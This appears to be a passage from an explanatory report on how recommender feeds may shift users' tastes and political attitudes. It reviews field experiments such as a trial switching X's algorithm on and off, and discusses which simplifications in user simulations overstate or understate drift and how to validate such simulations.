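These experiments can test several parts of a drift simulation, but each outcome tests a different part.

| What researchers measured | Where | What it can test in a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the platform | Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, X | Whether simulated users should be able to leave or cut down |
| Choices after the recommendations changed | Liu and colleagues' site, YouTube, Spotify | The choice model |
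| Recommendations after viewing changed | YouTube | The recommender policy |
| Policy opinions and warmth toward parties | All the political experiments | The update rule, if the simulation models attitudes |

The last row is not evidence for or against a simulation about tastes, because attitudes and tastes can change separately. Piccardi and colleagues' participants felt differently about the other party after ten days, but they may have been just as keen as before to read angry posts about it.

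A forecast of taste based on the 2020 Facebook data would depend heavily on assumptions that these experiments did not test. Suppose people's interest in like-minded posts moves toward the share of such posts they see, as under the mere-exposure rule. Over 91 days, someone with the changed feed saw about 23,000 posts. Even with a step size η of 0.0001, a tenth of the lowest value in the earlier worked example, their interest would end up about 16 percentage points below that of someone with the usual feed. If only one post in 50 affects their interest, the predicted difference is less than one percentage point.

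In the study by Nyhan and colleagues, participants' engagement rates rose instead of falling. This counts against the larger prediction, unless the ranking had left only the most appealing like-minded posts in the feed. Facebook could have checked this by showing both groups the same set of posts at the end.

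## Whether short experiments miss effects that build up or persist

Most people in the Facebook and Instagram experiments had probably used a ranked feed for years before researchers changed it for three months. If their opinions didn't change during those months, that wouldn't show that the ranked feed had no effect. It may have changed their opinions long before the experiment, and those opinions may persist when the feed changes. It may also have led people to follow accounts that keep supplying the same sort of posts under any ranking. A slow effect could also be too small to see after three months but large after ten years.

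This reasoning can explain away almost any null result, so it needs its own evidence. One way to test it is to compare the effect of switching an algorithm on for people who haven't been using it with the effect of switching it off for people who have.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023 without the company's cooperation. X let users choose between "For you", a ranked feed that includes posts from accounts they don't follow, and "Following", which shows the newest posts from accounts they do follow. The researchers recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final sample was 4,965 people, of whom 76% had used "For you", X's default,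 before the trial and 24% had used "Following".

Among the people who started on the chronological feed, 580 switched to the algorithm and 626 stayed. Those who switched ended up 0.12 SD more conservative than those who stayed (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current news. They gave more priority to issues such as immigration, inflation and crime, were more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and took a more pro-Kremlin view of the war in Ukraine. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, with an estimate of 0.02 SD, also in the conservative direction. Neither switch detectably changed partisanship or affective polarization.

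These are all political attitudes, and the trial didn't measure tastes. It did measure which accounts people followed, which drift simulations usually leave out. Among the 2,387 participants who let the researchers record their lists, those who switched the algorithm on were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account than those who kept the chronological feed. They also followed a larger number of conservative activists, by 0.18 SD. Switching the algorithm on had no detectable effect on their following of liberal accounts or news outlets, and switching it off made no significant difference to the types of account people followed.

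The new accounts people followed changed what they would see even without the algorithm. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both of a participant's feeds, whichever one they were using. At the end of the trial, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had kept the chronological feed. This estimate is very uncertain (2.6 to 15.5 points) because only 599 people in the whole trial ran the extension at the end.

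The algorithm shifted the feed only slightly to the right. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts made up 32.0% and 33.0%. The largest change was in posts from news organisations, which fell from 26.7% in the chronological feed to 11.3% in the algorithmic one. Posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

About 85% of participants reported keeping to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the extension recorded 89% of its users on their assigned feed. Such lapses usually make the estimated effect smaller than the effect of the feed itself. About 22% of people dropped out before the final survey. Those who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to leave (22.7% against 20.9%), but the researchers checked how far selective dropout could distort the results and concluded that it didn't explain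 them.

### How a lasting effect can look like no effect

Gauthier and colleagues think that followed accounts help explain the asymmetry. An invented example shows how. Suppose that accounts people follow because of the algorithm supply none of a new user's feed at first and 10% of it after seven weeks. A long-time user already gets 20% of their feed from such accounts. Once the algorithm is off, this user gradually unfollows them, and the share shrinks by 1% of its current size each week:

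20% × 0.99^7 = 18.6%

Switching the algorithm on changed the feed by 10 percentage points, while switching it off changed it by only 1.4, about a seventh as much. If opinions move in proportion, a trial that finds an effect of 0.12 SD from switching the algorithm on should find only about 0.016 SD from switching it off. Researchers would need around 61,000 people in each group to detect the smaller effect reliably. Yet the algorithm changed the long-time user's feed twice as much as the new user's, and half of that change would remain 69 weeks after the algorithm was switched off.

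The example leaves out posts from accounts people don't follow, which disappear as soon as the algorithm is switched off. On X, switching the algorithm off did change people's feeds, mainly by showing more posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets. But the share of conservative content didn't change significantly, whereas it rose by 0.35 SD when people switched the algorithm on. These results fit the explanation, although they come from the same small group with the extension.

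Followed accounts can't explain every null result. The like-minded experiment on Facebook reduced posts from friends, pages and groups that people had already chosen, and attitudes still didn't detectably change. Earlier exposure could explain that result only if opinions persist when the posts that may have produced them become rarer.

Better support comes from trials in which people stopped using Facebook, which removed both the ranking and the accounts they followed. As Gauthier and colleagues note, deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization in a 2018 trial. In a 2020 trial, it reduced reported votes for Trump, though the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. But people who leave Facebook also lose their friends' posts, the adverts and a habit that fills part of the day, so these trials can't show that followed accounts were responsible.

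### How far to trust the switch-on result

At most 1,206 of the 4,965 participants contribute to the switch-on estimate. Its interval implies a standard error, the typical size of chance variation in an estimate, of about 0.043 SD. By the usual standard, a trial can reliably detect an effect about 2.8 times its standard error, or 0.12 SD here. The effect that Gauthier and colleagues found is therefore about the smallest their design could reliably detect. They did not formally calculate a sample size beforehand, and their budget determined the number of participants.

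Estimates that only just reach statistical significance tend to be too large. If the true effect were 0.06 SD, a trial of this size would get a significant result in the right direction only when chance pushed the estimate above 0.085 SD, which would happen about 28% of the time. Those estimates would average about 0.11 SD, nearly twice the true effect. So the trial is better evidence that the algorithm moved opinions than that it moved them by 0.12 SD.

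The evidence for the asymmetry is fairly strong despite the small sample. If switching off reversed the effect of switching on, the two estimates should add up to roughly zero. They add up to 0.14 SD, with a standard error of about 0.05, and a sum that far from zero would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

However, the two estimates come from different kinds of people. Users of X have to choose the chronological feed, and those who had chosen it were slightly older, more often white, more often college graduates, and more likely to use X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the sample to even out these differences and still found the asymmetry. They couldn't reweight for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control, which might lead someone both to avoid the algorithm and to react differently to it. The effect also seems to come from Republicans and independents,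 with Democrats hardly changing, but the sample is too small to test this properly.

The people who switched the algorithm on weren't new to it, either. The platform introduced its feed algorithm in 2016, so many of them had probably used it before opting out. If early exposure has lasting effects, those effects should already have been present when the trial began, leaving less for the algorithm to change. Perhaps the 2023 algorithm promoted different accounts from earlier versions, or the earlier effects had worn off. The second possibility would weaken the case for persistence.

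Springer Nature told journalists that the effects persist "even after users return to a chronological feed", in a press release carried by Scimex as *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. The trial has only indirect evidence for this, because nobody in it switched the algorithm on and then off again. Long-time users of the algorithm didn't change when they left it, and people who had just started using it had followed accounts that would stay in their feeds if they went back to chronological order. Both findings make persistence plausible. The trial could have tested it directly by switching the new users back and surveying them a third time some months later.

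The public plan for the trial is also less specific than the published analysis. Hodler (2023), in *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes*, registered a comparison between people on the algorithmic and chronological feeds but did not mention splitting them by the feed they had used before. Judging from the published estimates, that comparison would give a difference of about 0.02 SD, which is well within the range of chance. The split is sensible because half of the participants stayed on the feed they already had, but a split that researchers don't announce in advance gives them one more chance to find an effect. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026), in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, that the team had expected some effect on attitudes but not such a one-sided one. The asymmetry therefore needs a second trial designed to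 test it.

Independent experts were more favourable. All four who commented in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) praised the study's rigour. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, thought the result complemented the Meta experiments. In his view, X's algorithm promoted whatever drew engagement, which in that setting happened to be more conservative. Belén Laspra of the University of Oviedo called the trial some of the most solid experimental evidence so far, but shared the concern about unmeasured traits. She also noted that opinions had shifted on particular issues while party identity stayed the same. Gauthier and colleagues have made their anonymised survey data public, but as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published an independent reanalysis.

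### From seven weeks to several years

Dolan also reports Widmer's view that effects of 0.08 to 0.12 SD are small by the usual conventions, but that they appeared after only seven weeks, whereas people use these feeds for years. The effect must slow down or fade at some point, because 0.12 SD every seven weeks would add up to about 4.5 SD in five years. The average X user would then be more conservative than practically everyone was at the start, and nothing like that has happened.

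A much slower drift would be harder to rule out. Suppose a feed moves people by 0.01 SD a month, or about 0.03 SD after three months. A trial would need roughly 17,400 people in each group to detect that reliably, though adjusting for their earlier answers could reduce the number. The effect after five years would depend on whether each month's change persists, fades or grows.

| What happens to each month's change | Total after 3 months | Total after 2 years | Total after 5 years |
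|---|---|---|---|
| It lasts in full | 0.030 SD | 0.24 SD | 0.60 SD |
| It fades by 3% a month | 0.029 SD | 0.17 SD | 0.28 SD |
| It fades by 10% a month | 0.027 SD | 0.09 SD | 0.10 SD |
| It lasts, but people stop changing after six months | 0.030 SD | 0.06 SD | 0.06 SD |

The totals are nearly identical after three months but differ tenfold after five years. Making a short trial longer helps much more than making it bigger. Distinguishing the first row from the third would take nearly two million people in each group at three months, but about 700 after two years.

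The trial on X contains a hint about which row is closer to the truth. If the algorithm's effects kept building up, its long-term users should look much more conservative than people who had used it for seven weeks, but they don't.

| At the end of the trial | Stayed chronological | Switched on for seven weeks | Already used the algorithm before the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities (average score out of 100) | 38 | 43 | 43 to 44 |
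| Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | 20% | 25% | 22% to 23% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33% | 41% | 40% to 41% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8% | 12% | 10% |

The last column gives the range across the two groups of existing algorithm users, one of which switched off for the trial. Seven weeks brought people roughly level with existing users, or slightly past them, on all four measures. One explanation is that the algorithm's effect builds up mostly within weeks and then stops growing, as in the last row of the earlier table. The invented example's 20% for long-time users would then be too high, but the asymmetry doesn't depend on it. If they started at 10% instead, switching off would change their feeds by only 0.7 percentage points.

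This comparison isn't random, though, because people had chosen their own feeds before the trial. Perhaps people who prefer the chronological feed lean further left than the default users would have without any algorithm, or perhaps the questions about Trump and Ukraine were too recent for years of use to show. Seven weeks of data can't show whether either explanation is right. Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid told Science Media Centre Spain that nobody yet knows whether the effect lasts, grows or weakens, and that the study can't show how the algorithm would affect someone new to X.

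The same uncertainty applies to tastes. A null result in a short trial puts an upper limit on how fast tastes change, but a programmer who simulates five years also has to set how fast those changes fade, and usually has to guess.

### Friends, creators and news outlets

Even a long trial would miss some effects if it randomised one person at a time. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, notes that changing a feed algorithm "does not affect individuals in isolation". A woman whose feed is chronological still sees what her friends repost, and they may have found it through the algorithm. Some of the algorithm's effect therefore reaches the comparison group, so the difference between the groups understates the effect of changing everyone's feed.

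The way creators and news outlets respond to ranking is a bigger problem. A few thousand people changing feeds won't alter what anyone posts, because creators write for the millions who still have the usual ranking. Suppose the usual ranking rewards angry posts, so creators post more of them, and this moves every user's opinions by 0.20 SD whichever feed they use. Suppose the ranking also moves the opinions of people who use it by another 0.05 SD. A trial would find only the 0.05 SD, a fifth of the total, however many people it recruited and however long it ran. The effect on the whole population could also be smaller than the effect in the trial, for example if angry conservative posts prompted liberals to organise and post more.

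X's algorithm cut the share of posts from news organisations by more than half. If an outlet lost most of its readers as a result, it might post less or adopt the style of the activists who outrank it. People with chronological feeds would see those changes too, so a trial comparing the two groups would not detect them.

Researchers can try to estimate such effects with a model. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitted one to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. One part of the model determines which posts users see, and another determines which of those they retweet. In every month the researchers simulated, when they gave all users a chronological feed, users spread their retweets over more accounts, and the audiences of different groups of accounts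 overlapped more. A trial that surveys individuals would miss such a change, because the overlap between audiences is a property of the whole network.

The model did better than assuming that each month would repeat the last, except in March 2020, when Covid reached Italy. It was less successful at predicting the separation between audiences. The simulated and real figures correlated only moderately (0.61), and the simulated audiences were nearly always too separate. The model also excludes two of the effects described above. Pisani and colleagues take the politicians' and outlets' activity from the data, so a new feed can't change how much they post. Simulated users also can't retweet an account they didn't retweet the month before, which rules out the kind of new connection that Gauthier and colleagues found. The results concern retweets and don't show whether anyone's tastes or opinions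 would change.

### A trial that would settle the matter

To find out whether effects build up, researchers would need to recruit people with no earlier exposure, as they opened their accounts. They would randomly assign some to a chronological feed for the whole trial and others to an algorithmic feed that began on the first day, after six months, after a year or after two years. Everyone would answer the same questions on the same dates, so researchers could compare responses from the same week among people who had used the algorithm for two years, one year or not at all.

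The experimenters would also turn the algorithm off for some people after a year. Half of them would keep the accounts they had followed, while the feed would hide every account the other half had followed since the algorithm was turned on. If opinions moved back only in the group with hidden accounts, those accounts had been sustaining the effect. If opinions moved back in neither group, the change in opinion had lasted without them. Showing everyone a test slate from time to time would similarly test whether changes in taste had lasted.

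With about 700 people per group remaining after two years, a trial could tell permanent drift from drift that fades by 10% a month. If 30% of participants left each year, it would have to start with about 1,500 per group, and it would work only if the same kinds of people left each group. To measure spillovers, researchers would have to change the feed for whole towns or circles of friends, which would take far more people. No trial inside one country could fully capture how creators respond to the existing ranking, because the rest of the world would still use it.

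Only a platform can run such a trial on its own algorithm, and platforms rarely let outsiders take part. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) suggests using open networks such as Bluesky, where independent researchers can build a ranking and assign it to real users without asking the company. A long trial there could show whether follows and opinions outlast the algorithm that prompted them. But the participants would be people who had chosen Bluesky, and the ranking would be one that researchers had written, so preferences could still drift at a quite different speed on X or YouTube.

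## Which simplifications of the user overstate drift and which understate it

Without a trial like that, forecasts of drift have to come from simulated users, who are much simpler than people. A simplification overstates drift if it makes the recommender move simulated tastes further than the same policy would move real ones, and understates drift if it makes the recommender move them less. Readers who know a simulation's errors can judge whether its result is an upper limit on real drift, a lower limit or neither.

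### Users who never refuse, tire or leave

Some simulated users accept every recommendation, which overstates drift if tastes change through consumption, because real people are choosier. At the start of Yu and colleagues' experiment, news made up a smaller share of what participants watched than of what YouTube recommended. In the earlier worked example, a user who accepted one recommendation in five drifted less than a third as far as one who accepted them all. This simplification matters less if seeing an item is enough to change a taste, as in Carroll and colleagues' update rule, because declining the item then doesn't prevent the change.

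Simulations also often leave out boredom. Under the mere-exposure rule, seeing more of a topic always makes a user like it more, but Curmei and colleagues also describe experiments in which liking fell. People who looked at paintings three times, for 15 seconds each, ended up liking them about 12 points less on a 100-point scale, or about 4% of the scale per viewing. In the mere-exposure experiment with pictures of products, liking rose by a similar amount, about 3% of the scale per viewing. Neither result is much evidence about taste for a whole topic, since someone can tire of a song without tiring of jazz.

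*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested repetition in a setting closer to a feed. Bandit algorithms learn which option people like best by trying the options out, and the standard versions assume that people's enjoyment of each option stays fixed. To test that assumption, the researchers paid online workers to read 50 comics, ten from each of five series, and rate each comic from 1 to 9. Forty people read the five series in rotation, and another 38 read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. Both groups read the same comics, so their average ratings should have matched if enjoyment was fixed.

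Ratings differed between people who read the comics in rotation and people who read them in blocks, even though the task took less than 30 minutes. Those who read in rotation rated the liberal political cartoons 0.57 points higher, the conservative ones 0.45 points higher and a family series 0.29 points higher. The differences for the other two series were small enough to be chance. Averaged over all five series, comics read in blocks scored about 0.3 points lower. Mere exposure should have raised the ratings of comics read in blocks, because a person's interest in a series should grow during an unbroken run of it. Boredom fits the results better, although tiredness could also have lowered the ratings of whichever series came last.

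The pattern reversed among daily comics readers, who preferred the blocks for all five series, by 0.39 to 0.69 points. Lighter readers preferred the rotation by 0.55 to 1.48 points. If that difference is real, a simulation that applies one rule to everyone would get the direction wrong for some users. But there were only 17 daily readers in one group and 16 in the other, and a few generous raters among the 16 could have raised the scores for every series. The margins of error are also probably too narrow, because the researchers calculated them by resampling individual ratings, and ratings from the same person tend to be alike.

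Liu, Zhou and colleagues chose comics partly because most people have no strong tastes in them. They expected recommendations to affect established tastes, such as those in music, much less. The experiment is therefore good evidence that enjoyment isn't perfectly fixed, but a poor guide to how far settled tastes move. It also ended with the session, so it can't show whether any change lasted.

Most simulated users also stay until the simulation ends. In the worked example with a step size of 0.01, a user closed 63% of the gap between their original interest and full interest over 100 items about topic A. A user who disliked the feed and quit after 20 items would close only 18%. People cut back on feeds they find less engaging, as Facebook and Instagram users did when researchers gave them chronological feeds in 2020. Leaving out quitting overstates drift across everyone who signed up. For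 the people who remain, the error could go either way, because a recommender that retrains on them alone may serve their existing interests more strongly.

Other sources of information limit drift as well as slowing it. Suppose someone starts with an interest of 0.3 in topic A and the platform then recommends only A. If they consume only recommendations, their interest approaches 1, but if half of what they consume comes from friends, radio and other sites, where 30% of the material is about A, it settles at 0.65, because A makes up 65% of everything they consume. A simulated user with no other source is unrealistic, since many of the views of far-right videos in the Nielsen panel came from links outside YouTube. Outside material can also push in the same direction as the recommender, but the recommender doesn't cause that extra drift.

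The most direct way to overstate drift is to build in tastes that attract users, as Carroll and colleagues openly did with two regions in their circle of tastes. Real tastes may also differ in how much engagement they produce. In D'Ignazi and colleagues' study, for instance, people with extreme views liked and shared more, but the study didn't measure whether a recommender could gain by moving a moderate person toward those views. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that their "preferences" stand for behaviour in the moment and are badly suited to representing long-term preferences, so a large swing in their simulation might correspond to a change of mood in a real person.

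### Simulated worlds that hold too much still

Simulations that hold users' tastes fixed understate drift because they rule it out. Most simulations also leave out the accounts users follow, and those accounts may explain why switching off X's algorithm didn't undo its effects.

A simulation that leaves out influence between users can understate or overstate drift. If a recommender moves a whole group of friends toward football, each of them also hears more about football from the others, so a simulation of isolated users will understate the shift. If the recommender moves one friend toward football and another toward opera, their conversations may partly reverse both shifts, and the simulation would then overstate how far they drift apart.

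Simulations usually also have a fixed catalogue, so no new items appear when users' tastes move. Real creators would probably make more of whatever attracts the growing audience, which gives the recommender more of it to offer and may draw in more people. This suggests a fixed catalogue understates drift. It could instead overstate drift if creators respond to bored audiences by trying something new. The feed experiments can't measure either response from creators.

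Simulated recommenders are often weaker than commercial ones. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say that theirs is simpler than YouTube's. It uses only a record of which of 600 items each user has consumed, so it can't distinguish a video someone loved from one they abandoned. A better recommender would get more of its suggestions accepted, which should increase drift if consumption strengthens existing interests. But its suggestions may also match what people already want, leaving less reason for their tastes to change. Whether a weak recommender overstates or understates drift therefore depends on how the simulation updates users' preferences, although understatement seems more likely when consumption strengthens existing interests.

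A simulation that gives every user the average step size can overstate average drift and still miss the users who are unusually easy to influence. Suppose nine-tenths of users have a step size of 0.001 and the rest have one of 0.091, so the average is 0.01. After 100 items about topic A, the first group has moved 9.5% of the way toward that topic and the second has moved practically all the way, for an overall average of 19%. The simulation would predict 63% for everyone, which is more than three times the actual average but far too low for the second group, whose original tastes have almost disappeared.

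A feed experiment could miss them too. If 2% of people move by a full standard deviation and nobody else moves, the average effect is 0.02 SD, and researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect it reliably. Behaviour can be this concentrated: in Chen and colleagues' panel, a handful of members accounted for most of the time spent on extremist channels. But we can't tell from the panel whether those few people were easy to influence or had wanted such videos all along.

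### Ratings and likes that do not reflect taste

Researchers who calibrate a simulation often treat a rating or a like as a direct measure of what someone wants. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, found in three laboratory experiments that people's ratings move toward the rating the system predicts for them. In one, everyone watched the same episode of a television comedy, and the researchers made up the predictions. People who saw a prediction of 4.5 stars out of 5 before watching rated the episode 3.48 on average, while those who saw a prediction of 1.5 rated it 2.78.

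The gap was 0.55 stars when people saw the prediction only after the episode and 0.70 when they saw it beforehand, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance. A prediction shown after the episode can't have changed how much people enjoyed it at the time, so at least part of the effect is probably on what people report. When the researchers described the system as an early, tentative version, the gap shrank to 0.25 stars, a gap that could be due to chance.

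These figures imply that each additional star in the prediction raised the reported rating by about 0.2 stars. A simulation with an update rule fitted to such ratings would treat this increase as a change in taste and overstate drift. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* also describes the ratings as contaminating the recommender's inputs, which makes its future suggestions worse.

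People also change their behaviour deliberately to influence what they see next. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it. After a warm-up session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The player actually chose songs at random for everyone, so the groups differed only in what they had been told. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second.

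Participants could have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. To check this, the researchers promised half of the participants personal recommendations at the end and told the other half that the study was about the general population's tastes. The two groups differed on almost every measure, which suggests that people were also trying to get better recommendations. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they did this on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked so that they wouldn't get too many similar ones, while others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

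It is hard to say whether a simulation overstates or understates drift when it leaves out users who act strategically to steer their recommendations. Someone who skips a favourite pop song to avoid a week of pop slows the feedback loop, so leaving out such users would overstate drift. The opposite is true of someone who likes every jazz track to get more jazz, because this speeds up the loop. The risk for calibration is clearer, since if a platform announced that likes now counted for more, its logs could show a sudden rise in likes without any change in taste.

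| Simplification | Likely error in predicted drift | Evidence on real people |
|---|---|---|
| Users take whatever the system offers | Overstates | YouTube users watched a smaller share of news than the site recommended |
| Users never get bored | Overstates for most people | Readers generally rated comics lower in blocks, but daily readers did the reverse |
| Users never leave | Overstates overall, unclear for those who stay | People spent less time on Facebook and Instagram with chronological feeds |
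| Users have no other source | Overstates | Many far-right views on YouTube came from outside links |
| Some tastes attract by design | Overstates | People with extreme views share more, but the pull on others is unmeasured |
| Tastes are fixed | Understates | Enjoyment of comics changed within half an hour |
| Users follow no accounts | Understates | New follows on X altered people's chronological feeds |
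| Users don't influence each other | Understates shared drift, may overstate drift apart | Trials that randomise individuals can't measure this |
| Creators don't adapt | Probably understates | Small feed experiments can't measure this |
| The recommender is weaker than a real one | Depends on the update rule | YouTube offered extremist viewers more of what they watched than a simulated system did |
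| Everyone is equally easy to influence | Understates for a minority, overstates the average | A few people accounted for most viewing of extremist channels |
| Users don't try to steer the system | Unknown | Instructions about the algorithm nearly doubled the use of likes and dislikes |
| Ratings equal tastes | Overstates | Ratings moved toward the displayed prediction |

### How two errors can cancel

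Counting how many simplifications overstate drift and how many understate it doesn't give the overall error, because one large error can outweigh several small ones. Opposite errors can also cancel, so a simulation can match the data and still be wrong about users' tastes.

Suppose again that a person starts with an interest of 0.3 in topic A and the platform recommends nothing else. They take a recommendation with probability a and otherwise choose by taste. If p is their current interest, the share of topic A in what they consume is:

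share of A = a + (1 − a) × p

As in the earlier example, the expected gap between p and 1 shrinks by a fraction a × η with each item, so after n items:

p = 1 − 0.7 × (1 − aη)^n

Suppose a platform's records show that topic A makes up 60% of what such users consume after 100 items. All four settings below reproduce that figure.

| Recommendations taken (a) | Step size η | Share of A after 100 items | Share of A if recommendations then stop | Share of A after 1,000 items if they continue |
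|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.045 | 60% | 55% | 99% |
| 20% | 0.017 | 60% | 50% | 98% |
| 40% | 0.0012 | 60% | 33% | 74% |
| 43% | 0 | 60% | 30% | 60% |

If the second row is correct, a simulation in which people take recommendations at twice the true rate, with a step size about 14 times too small, still matches the observed 60%. But it predicts that tastes have barely moved, when they have gone from 30% to 50%. The opposite pair of errors would make it predict a large change in tastes when there has been little.

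Topic A starts at 44% of consumption in the second row and 60% in the fourth, so early data would help tell these rows apart. But a real recommender improves over time. If people's tastes stayed fixed while the share of recommendations they took rose from 20% to 43%, topic A's share of their consumption would also rise from 44% to 60%. A simulation can therefore match both the beginning and the end of the record and still get the cause wrong.

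Recording clicks on recommendations isn't quite enough to measure a, either, because the click rate includes choices that people's own taste would have produced. A football fan who clicks on a recommended match, for example, might have searched for it anyway. The most direct way to tell the rows apart is to stop recommending topic A to a random group of people and see what they choose.

### Predicting before the experiment

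In a fair test, researchers would publish their prediction before such an experiment begins, with a range for each group and a statement of which results would count as a failure. They would release the program, its settings and the calibration data at the same time. Otherwise, they could adjust a and η afterwards until the simulation fitted the results, which is possible for any row of the table.

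The published prediction should cover the direction of the drift, the ranking of the policies and the size of the effect. Suppose the experiment recommends 100 items about topic A to one group and then stops, while a comparison group gets none and continues to choose A 30% of the time. The first three rows of the table all predict that interest in A will rise, and all three would also predict more drift from a feed full of A than from one half full of it. Only the size of the effect would show which row was right, because the predicted differences are 25, 20 and 3 percentage points. With one choice per person, about 90 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 20 points reliably, while a difference of 3 points would take about 3,800.

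A complicated simulation should predict better than a baseline that assumes tastes won't change at all, so that baseline would be a useful standard. Researchers would also need separate predictions for what the platform shows, what people choose from it and how they respond to a common test slate afterwards. If the simulation gets total consumption right but two of these parts wrong, its errors have cancelled each other out.

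Platforms sometimes change their ranking during an experiment, as Meta did in 2020. Researchers could keep such a change from affecting the test by freezing the simulated users before the experiment and afterward feeding them the slates that the real participants saw. The prediction would then fail only if the simulated users responded differently from real people.

Parts of this test already exist. Hsu and colleagues compared simulated YouTube Music sign-ups with live results, and D'Ignazi and colleagues used one experiment to predict choices in another, but both studies kept tastes fixed. Cen and colleagues derived two predictions from a mathematical model of the user and registered their analysis plan in advance. They predicted only that behaviour would differ between groups, and didn't fit the model to estimate by how much.

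In a survey of work up to the end of 2021, Stavinova and colleagues complain that a lack of methodological standards often made it impossible to learn how to validate a simulation properly.
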